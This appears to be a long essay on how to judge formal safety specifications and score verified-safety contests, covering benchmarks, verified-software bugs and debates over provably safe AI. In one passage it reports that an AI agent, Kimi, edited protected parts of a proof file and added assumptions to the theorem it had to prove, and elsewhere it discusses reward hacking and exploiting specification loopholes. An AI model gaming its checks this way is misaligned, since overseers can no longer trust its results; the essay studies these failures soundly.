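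Take the earlier rule that a train's doors never open while it is moving. Suppose a controller receives the train's speed and returns `true` to open the doors:

```
def Safe (c : ℕ → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ speed, 0 < speed → c speed = false

-- some controller meets the rule
example : ∃ c, Safe c := ⟨fun _ => false, fun _ _ => rfl⟩

-- some controller breaks the rule
example : ∃ c, ¬ Safe c :=
  ⟨fun _ => true, fun h => by have := h 1 (by norm_num); simp at this⟩
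```

The first proof shows that the rule isn't contradictory, and the second shows that not every controller meets it. An organiser should require both, since a kernel can check them and they rule out some embarrassing mistakes. But the first proof uses `fun _ => false`, a useless controller that never opens the train's doors. The proofs would be better evidence that the rule is adequate if the first used a controller from a train in service and the second used one that had caused an accident.

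The organiser could add a requirement that the doors open whenever the train is stationary. This excludes the useless controller, but it also means the doors must open when the train stops at a red signal on a bridge.

### Running the specification on known cases

A broader test is to collect many cases that people have already judged and check whether the specification accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest website. In each task, an AI agent reads a problem in English and writes two formal conditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One condition defines valid inputs, and the other defines correct outputs. A computer can't normally run such conditions, so the team extended Verus to turn them into a program that accepts or rejects a given case.

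In one example, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that allows any position where the number occurs will accept every correct answer, so the mistake shows up only when the specification is tested with a wrong one. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it wrongly accepts the position of the last 20.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of six models, wrote specifications that passed all the tests in 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 57.8%, but it would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. So for nearly a fifth of the 581 tasks, its specification accepted everything it should have, but also something it shouldn't have. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the model could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

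Having a language model read the specifications is cheaper but less reliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

The tests cover only cases that somebody has thought of. For train doors, an organiser can take bad cases from decades of accident reports, but a new kind of AI system has no such record.

### Planting faults

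An organiser with too few bad cases can create more by making small changes to a correct program, such as replacing < with ≤, and then check whether the specification rejects the altered versions. This is called mutation testing. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* uses altered reference programs to find specifications that are too permissive.

Researchers can also test a specification by altering a program's correct output directly and checking whether the specification still accepts it. The software in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) does this by flipping true to false, changing a number slightly, or inserting or deleting an item in a list. In one of the paper's examples, a program should return true exactly when a list was sorted and then rotated. A draft specification requires only that the list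 have this property *if* the program returns true, so a program that always returns false would pass. Flipping one correct answer from true to false reveals the mistake, because the specification still accepts the altered answer.

Feng and colleagues ran this test on the specifications in two Lean benchmarks, CLEVER and VERINA. It found 13 problems in VERINA's 189 tasks and 18 in CLEVER's 161 within a day on one laptop. The VERINA problems took nine minutes to find. An AI prover that tried to establish whether pairs of specifications were equivalent took about eight hours, but it brought the total for VERINA to 16.

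The method works best when each input has only one correct output. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) points out that when several outputs are acceptable, a change may turn one valid output into another and cause a false alarm. In the train door example, changing "open" to "closed" at speed 0 would show that the rule lets a stationary train keep its doors shut. The rule should allow this on a bridge but not at a platform, so a person has to interpret the finding.

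Planted faults can also miss a specification that is too strict. Feng and colleagues had an AI system write specifications for 188 of VERINA's tasks, and found three that were wrong because they imposed unwarranted restrictions in unusual cases. Testing hadn't revealed these errors because the correct answers in the tests happened to satisfy the restrictions.

More seriously for safety, a planted fault can involve only things the specification mentions. The train controller receives a number called `speed`, and no change to the controller's output will reveal that a broken sensor can report a speed of 0 on a moving train.

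### Grading against a hidden reference

If a trusted specification exists, one can try to prove that a new one is equivalent to it. For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote Lean specifications for 161 short programming problems. Each specification took an average of 25 minutes to write, plus 15 minutes for a colleague to review. An AI system is given the problem in English and must write its own specification, prove it equivalent to the hidden one, write a program, and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. The best systems in the original evaluation did all this for one of the 161 problems.

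*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also compares specifications with a reference, but uses tests when a prover can't settle the comparison. A typical task has five good test cases and 12 bad ones. Proving seemed to be by far the hardest part. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs in a single attempt at each. A specialised prover completed 11.2%, and the best rate rose to 20.1% when models could revise a proof up to 64 times using Lean's error messages.

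Results improved quickly:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How specifications are graded | Best result for specifications | Best result for proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 | Proof of equivalence to a hidden reference | 3 in 2025, 67 in 2026 | 14 in 2025, 105 in 2026 |
| VERINA | 189 | Prover, then tests, using a reference | 52.3% in 2025, 183 of 188 in 2026 | 20.1% in 2025, 159 of 183 in 2026 |
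| Vericoding benchmark | 12,504 | Not graded, because entrants receive them | – | 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus, 82% in Dafny (2025) |
| Verus-SpecGym | 581 | Known good and bad cases | 77.8% in 2026 | Not tested |

The two years' results aren't strictly comparable. Feng and colleagues assessed their own system, partly by hand, to get the figure of 183 of 188 for VERINA, and the 159 proofs came from a system that received both the specification and the program. Still, proofs no longer look like the main obstacle on short programs, and stronger models have come out since these tests.

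Errors in the benchmark offer another explanation for CLEVER's 67, which looks like an exception because it suggests that AI systems still can't specify most of these simple problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, through the whole benchmark and examined the failures. They found that the hidden reference itself was wrong in 80 of the 161 problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

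Most of the errors came from writing the intended condition incorrectly in Lean. In 15 problems, the reference used "and" where it needed "if … then". Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. A specification that says "the list isn't empty *and* the result is its largest number" is impossible to meet, because someone can give the program an empty list. In 12 problems, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently than the writer intended. Most of the other errors were misreadings of the English.

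For another 13 problems, the reference was sound, but the English also allowed a different sensible reading. Sosso and colleagues tried to overcome such differences by asking Claude for every admissible reading of the problems it hadn't yet matched. Claude produced 290 candidates for 105 problems, but only 15 were equivalent to the reference.

Over all its runs, Claude wrote a specification that seemed defensible for 159 of the 161 problems, but the kernel confirmed a match with the reference for only 67. The kernel's count is objective, but it measures agreement with references that were wrong half the time. Although the count of 159 is closer to what an organiser wants to know, it relies on the agents' own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected for evident errors.

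A second reference, added to check the first, would itself need checking. For CLEVER, this ended when the people who had written the references agreed that the references did not say what they had meant. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A programming exercise has an author who can say what was intended, but a safety specification has to satisfy passengers, regulators and neighbours, who may want different things.

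Equivalence proofs also have technical weaknesses. In CLEVER, the theorem to prove is that a program meets one specification exactly when it meets the other. If no program can meet either, the theorem is true however different the specifications are, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Requiring a verified program for each specification would prevent this. A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean that a specification is wrong, since *SpecSyn* (2026) notes that automatic verifiers can't always complete the proof for a correct one.

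An entrant trying to meet a faulty specification may not notice the fault. Claude reported a fault in 44 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or supporting definition, but in 34 others it produced a program with an accepted proof. It was especially likely to produce such a program when the fault made the specification looser.

A new safety claim usually has no reference specification, since the organiser would already be using one if it existed. Two teams could still write specifications independently and try to prove them equivalent. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies this idea to pairs of AI agents that start from the same text. Any disagreement between the specifications shows where to look for a mistake, but they may agree only because both teams overlooked the same thing.

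### Expert review and bugs in verified software

Review by colleagues did not prevent the errors in CLEVER. In VERINA, at least two authors reviewed each task, and about 8% of the tasks still had problems. Evidence from larger programs suggests that reviewers do better when they are independent and have a published standard to compare against, and that they should look beyond the specification.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or made them return incorrect results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes their finding that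 all the bugs were in the specifications, the tools, or the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk. The team found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL's *Study of correctness of verified systems* mention that a specification can be too weak because it doesn't require the system to carry out each request at most once. Suppose a bank's reply gets lost and the customer's computer sends the same payment again. Without that requirement, a verified system may make the payment twice.

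#### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software argued over libcrux, a cryptographic library that Cryspen has partly verified in the proof-oriented language F*. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote for Cryspen that nobody had yet found a bug in the company's verified code. On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) described three errors, two in a specification and one in a proof.

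The first concerns ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits. To recover a number from its compressed form y, the standard computes 3329y/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A computer can do this by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, to 3329y, then dividing by 2ᵈ and dropping the remainder. The specification always added 1664, which is the right constant for compression but not for decompression, so when d = 1, it decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0.

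For four values of d, anyone who had run the specification on the input 0 would have noticed that it disagrees with the standard. Symbolic Software claims that the two disagree on every input for these values and for d = 11, but this is an exaggeration, since the two formulas agree on about 69% of inputs when d = 11.

The program used the right formula, so the error was in the specification. Trying to prove that the code met the specification should have revealed this, because the proof would have failed. But according to Symbolic Software, the build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them.

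Another error was the false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit into one bit. Here the problem was that nobody had run the proof. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen reverifies all the code before accepting any change. Symbolic Software replies that the build skips slow modules by default, including the one with this lemma, and that it found no automated run with the full check turned on. A contest that followed the checking procedure for Lean entries would have caught both gaps in the list of axioms.

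Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, later extended the count to 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software and so isn't neutral, but Bhargavan's own record shows a similar pattern. HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan worked on, has 135,000 lines of code generated from a verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users found bugs in the unverified code more often.

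#### Missing specifications and faulty tools

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The experimenter removed the theorems so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked it to find bugs. Claude ran the program about 106 million times on deliberately strange inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a bug in Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base, and a way to crash lean-zip with a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes of data. No proof had failed, because nobody had written a specification for the part of the program that reads such files.

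One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, this would be a poor contest specification, since a program that copies its input unchanged would also meet it.

Tools that check proofs and designs can also be wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes tests with random programs that uncovered 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code. Similar tests found that major commercial tools for comparing chip designs with their software models could wrongly report a match. Engineers rely on these tools to approve designs for manufacture. The bugs were failures of the trusted base, and the developers have since fixed them.

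These cases don't give a failure rate, because the investigators chose where to look. They do suggest that reviewers should spend much of their time on the code that connects verified components to unverified ones, and on the assumptions about everything the proof doesn't cover. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that a specification can put the boundary between trusted and untrusted components in the wrong place, and that a proof based on it won't reveal the mistake. It also warns that an organisation facing a deadline may weaken a specification until the proof passes, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as strictly as changes to code.

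### Paying outsiders to defeat the specification

An organiser can also publish the specification before the main contest and pay anyone who submits a system that provably meets it but is still unacceptable. A kernel checks the proof, and judges decide whether the system is unacceptable. The controller that never opens the doors would win immediately, and the organiser would learn that the specification is flawed for one small award.

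No one seems to have published a trial of such a bounty for a formal specification. The closest evidence comes from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" each other's programs by finding inputs that break them even though they passed the official tests. Agarwal and colleagues took most of their bad cases from these hacks, and found that the hacks exposed faults in specifications that the official tests had missed. The hackers were attacking programs, not specifications, so this shows only that motivated opponents produce useful test cases.

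Entrants may attack a specification even without being invited to. In Sosso and colleagues' early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file that it wasn't allowed to change, sometimes adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Comparing each theorem with the organiser's copy stops this, but it doesn't stop an entrant from exploiting a loophole in the organiser's own text. The bounty is meant to find those loopholes.

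The bounty's rules have to describe unacceptable behaviour in ordinary language, because a formal definition would belong in the specification. The best option is probably a short brief with examples and a named panel of judges, and the panel should publish its reasons so that later entrants know what counts. The organiser should also pay for realistic situations that the world model leaves out, such as the broken speed sensor, because an entrant can't demonstrate those with a proof inside the model.

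After each award, the organiser can add the winning system to the collection of bad cases and repair the specification. The organiser should then retest known good systems, in case the repair has made the specification too strict. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that the specification is adequate, unless capable people or AI systems have spent serious effort trying to claim it.

### What a machine can score

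A machine can check a proof that at least one system meets the specification and at least one doesn't, or a proof that two specifications are equivalent. It can also count how many known cases the specification classifies correctly and how many planted faults it rejects. In a bounty, it can check that an entry meets the specification.

A person, not a machine, has to judge whether the known cases are representative, whether an altered output is actually wrong, which reading of the English is right, and whether a winning bounty entry is unacceptable. Not all of these judgements have to be repeated for each version of the specification. Once people have agreed that a controller that never opens its doors is unacceptable, a machine can check whether every later version rules it out.

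A specification is inadequate if even one unacceptable system has a valid proof of meeting it, but no number of passed tests can establish that it is adequate. An organiser should therefore publish the full test record with the specification rather than a single mark for adequacy. The record should include the cases tried, the size of the bounty and how long it has gone unclaimed.

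## Arguments for and against scoring safety guarantees by proof

Even a flawless proof leaves some doubt about whether a system is safe, because nobody can be certain that the specification is adequate. Some researchers think proofs are still the best evidence anyone could have about a powerful AI system. Critics expect such proofs to miss most of the danger. Others would use them for software, network protocols and hardware, and rely on different methods for everything else.

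### The case for proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Nobody could trust a hostile AGI's advice or its account of its own behaviour, but however intelligent it was, it couldn't prove a mathematical falsehood. People could therefore let it write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and trust only the software that checks the proof. This checker can be short, as the one for the proof system Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. People would still write the specification, with help from AI.

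Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into equipment, so that a DNA synthesiser, drone or graphics processor would not act without a valid proof that the action follows its rules. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also proposes a ban, comparable to the rules for selling drugs, on AGI without quantitative safety bounds.

The kernel bugs of 2026 complicate this argument, because a hostile system would look for such bugs. Judges can reduce that risk by running several independent kernels, but they have no comparable defence against a gap in the specification.

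Tegmark and Omohundro also call proof the only path to controllable AGI. They argue partly from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must have some way to be violated, which a capable attacker may find. This is right for a closed system that the axioms describe completely, but a proof about a device doesn't protect against an attacker who bribes its operator. Even in a closed system, the shortest proof could be far too long to write down. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

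Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a proof can rule out failures that testing misses. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof covers every case in the world model, including those testers would not think to try. But it applies to a description of the system, while testers examine the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using both.

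Supporters of safety proofs point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least puts these assumptions in writing, so regulators and the public can dispute them. How much this helps depends on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. At level 1, the model is a trained black-box simulator, and its assumptions are hardly more visible than those of the AI system. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. Even an audit may not reveal what a model leaves out, such as the half-second delay before a car's brakes take hold.

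### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody can prove safety against the threats that matter most in the near future. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified properties of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

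Dickson also considers a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make anything harmful. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating the human body for years. In 2022, simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes was at the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and compares what the proposal needs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

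A reader's comment on Dickson's essay calls its objection a straw man, because one could instead prove that a synthesiser rejects a fixed list of pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both this and a system that would bound the risk of harm from any given sequence. Dickson's objection is strong against the second proposal but hardly affects the first.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies more generally that a world model doesn't have to be exact as long as its claims are true. A model that specifies only that a machine stays below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Such a model also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, the lack of which Dickson considers another major obstacle.

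It is hard to find bounds that are both true and tight enough to be useful. The essay's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation, where three extra springs stand in for the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But by the essay's own account it has no certified error bound, so the robot's success doesn't show that such a simple model can support a guarantee.

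It is hard to imagine even a rough bound for human psychology. In a comment on the essay, one reader asks how anyone could construct such a bound for an AI system that might exploit people's weaknesses. The reader also asks what share of economically valuable work such systems could do if they were limited to tasks that people can formally verify.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about modelling by arguing that if AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it does in the most worrying scenarios, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan, including those nobody has thought of. A model good enough for an attack may therefore be far too limited for a guarantee.

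Part of the disagreement is about what advocates promise. Dickson takes them to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach doesn't rely on this, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about making harmful acts provably impossible, better than Dalrymple and colleagues, who would accept a proven upper limit on the risk.

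Dickson also expects any guarantee to cover only short periods. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a short guarantee can be enough if a simple backup controller can always take over. Engineers then need only prove that, for the next two steps or so, the main controller stays in states from which the backup can recover. They still need a reliable model of those steps and a backup that works.

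Even with a perfect world model, people would have to know that a proof describes the machine they are using. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that every circuit matches the proof, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to confirm which system is answering. A contest organiser can avoid this problem by running each submitted system on the contest's own machines, but the problem returns when a company deploys a copy.

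### ARIA's move towards software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple led until Nora Ammann took over. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

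The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled a strand of machine-learning research because general-purpose models would probably acquire the skills it needed anyway. The £18 million for that strand went to tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity instead. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

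In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann attributes the changes to rapid AI progress and the shrinking chance of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. So ARIA has not conceded that its critics were right about the physical world, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among later targets. But the programme now concentrates on work that its critics also support. Dickson expects code verification to remain worthwhile, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

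The argument for starting with software is that an attacker on a network can only send bits to code, so engineers can in principle describe everything the attacker might do. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, cites HACMS, an American programme in which vehicles with formally verified software, including a manned helicopter, withstood intensive attacks by experts. The call excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. It estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

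Simple security specifications can also have gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock that provably opened only for the correct code would have met the specification, even though the code was easy to guess.

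### How far the analogy with mathematics goes

The developer of an AI system gains from a weak safety specification and is often the person who knows the system well enough to write the specification, whereas whoever writes the formal statement for a mathematics contest usually gains nothing by making it easy. A safety specification also sets an acceptable level of risk, and Ammann wants the people who bear that risk to help choose it. Someone who formalises the Riemann hypothesis can misunderstand what Riemann meant, but doesn't have to negotiate the meaning with anyone.

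A safety statement can also be much longer than a mathematical one. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes four lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. A proof about compiled software requires a formal description of the processor's instructions. According to ARIA, these instructions are usually described only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and some ambiguities become apparent only when two processors behave differently. A judge would have to check the formal version of these documents before considering what the software is supposed to do.

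Mathlib keeps mathematical statements short because its users share reviewed definitions. ARIA's programme is trying to provide a common language for world models, which Ammann compares to the database language SQL. A shared library may be realistic for processors and network protocols, since millions of identical copies are in use. It is harder for the physical world because a safe distance between cars, unlike an even number, depends on the country, the vehicle and the weather. Reviewers would have to check a definition again each time somebody used it in new conditions.

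A very short proof of a famous conjecture suggests a mistake in the formal statement, but a short proof of a safety guarantee may not, because safety engineers design systems to have short proofs. For example, a mechanical lock that keeps train doors shut above walking pace is better than a complicated controller partly because its proof is simpler. A judge therefore needs a different sign that the guarantee is misstated, such as a proof that would work for any controller, not just the submitted one.

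A faulty mathematical statement can cost an organiser the prize money and distort a benchmark, but a faulty safety specification can lead to injuries, particularly if people have removed other precautions because they trusted the proof. If hardware ran any program with a valid proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, any attacker could exploit a loophole in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for monitoring after deployment because the world model may be wrong. In a comment on the defence of their approach, a critic argues that such monitoring would be pointless if a system's designers really believed they had a guarantee. The criticism is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, but it identifies a real danger, since a manager who hears the word "guaranteed" may see no reason to pay for monitoring.

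Finally, a safety claim, unlike a theorem, can become false if the world stops matching the world model. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof could lose relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is extremely reliable under the conditions in which AI systems operate. Changes in people's behaviour seem a more immediate problem. Drivers, for instance, may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. As Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, a safety certificate should therefore have an expiry date, after which the system stops or switches to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again.

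### Has AI made specifications the scarce part?

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. AI systems can now write millions of lines of formal mathematics in days. Software proofs have their own difficulties, but ARIA's decision to stop paying for specialised machine learning shows that the programme has become confident that general models will supply the proofs. Ammann expects that as proving becomes easier, people will increasingly have to trust the specifications and assumptions.

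Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates give different results. For short programs, AI systems already write most specifications correctly. Dickson thinks AI is unlikely to be a major help with modelling until it far exceeds human experts, because they have spent decades on biology and physics without producing anything close to the models that safety proofs would need. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2024, now that AI has proved theorems that human experts had failed to prove for more than a century. But proving a theorem requires only computation, while modelling a virus or a road also requires measurements, which can't be collected faster than the experiments can be run. AI also can't settle how much risk people ought to accept.

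So reliable knowledge of the world and agreement about what people want from the system are probably scarcer than formal specifications. A contest can pay for some of that knowledge, for example by rewarding measurements that contradict a world model, but it can't simply buy agreement.

When proofs are easy to produce, loopholes become more dangerous, because an entrant can try thousands of designs and submit whichever passing design is cheapest to build. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Easy proofs also let an organiser require each system to meet several independently written specifications, so that an unsafe system would pass only if every specification failed to rule it out. But each added specification may exclude some good systems, and two of them may contradict each other.

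### What a contest could score

#### Only mathematical claims

An organiser could limit the contest to claims that need no model of the world outside the computer, such as the correctness of a sorting program or a bound on a neural network's output. The contest could also allow claims about systems in a published simulator. The kernel could then score every entry.

Entrants would look for the simplest system that meets the specification and the easiest proof that it does. That is desirable if the specification covers everything that matters. Dalrymple argues in the ARIA interview that a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests, so an AI system is less likely to earn a reward without doing the task. An entrant can't succeed by memorising test cases, but can still exploit a specification that is too weak.

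Developers would also put more effort into problems that are easy to formalise. A prize for verified encryption software would probably produce useful software, but it would give entrants no reason to study how people misuse chatbots. The organiser should name the prize after the theorem and not call the winner a safe AI system.

#### Specifications and proofs separately

The alternative is to have people and attackers judge the specifications and have a machine check the proofs. ARIA's cybersecurity projects come close to this, though they are funded research rather than a contest. The call for proposals sets eight-week cycles. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a declared specification under a declared threat model, which states what an attacker can do. An independent red team watches the work and then spends a week trying to break the result. In the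 last week, the blue team studies the attacks and agrees with ARIA on its next target. According to the call, the red team is necessary because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may leave out realistic attacks.

Blue teams in such a system have a reason to choose a narrow specification and assume a weak attacker, since both make the proof easier and leave less for the red team to break. ARIA limits this by approving the targets. The red team's funding, about £2–3 million, doesn't depend on how many flaws it finds, so the team has little reason to exaggerate minor flaws but also no direct reward for persistence. A week without a successful attack, like an unclaimed bounty, is only weak evidence that the specification is adequate.

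An organiser who turned this into a contest would have to decide how to combine the scores for the specification and the proof. Adding them would be a mistake. Suppose a specification can earn up to 50 points and an accepted proof earns another 50. An entrant who proves that a train's doors never open might get 5 points for the specification and 55 in total, beating an entrant who wrote an excellent specification worth 45 points but hasn't finished the proof.

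It would be better to run two contests in sequence. In the first, entrants would write specifications for a published brief, and a panel would judge them with the help of paid attackers. Entrants would try to anticipate attacks and to write clearly enough to convince the panel. If the panel rewarded specifications only for surviving attacks, entrants would write them too narrowly for anyone to attack, so the panel also has to score how much of the brief each one covers. Attackers would look for whatever pays best, which is a reason to pay them by the seriousness of the flaws they find rather than the number.

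The organiser would then freeze the winning specification and open the second contest to everyone, using a kernel to check the proofs. Entrants would still look for loopholes missed in the first contest, and one of them might win with a system that nobody should use. The organiser would owe that entrant the prize for the proof, but the rules should state from the start that winning doesn't give permission to deploy the system.
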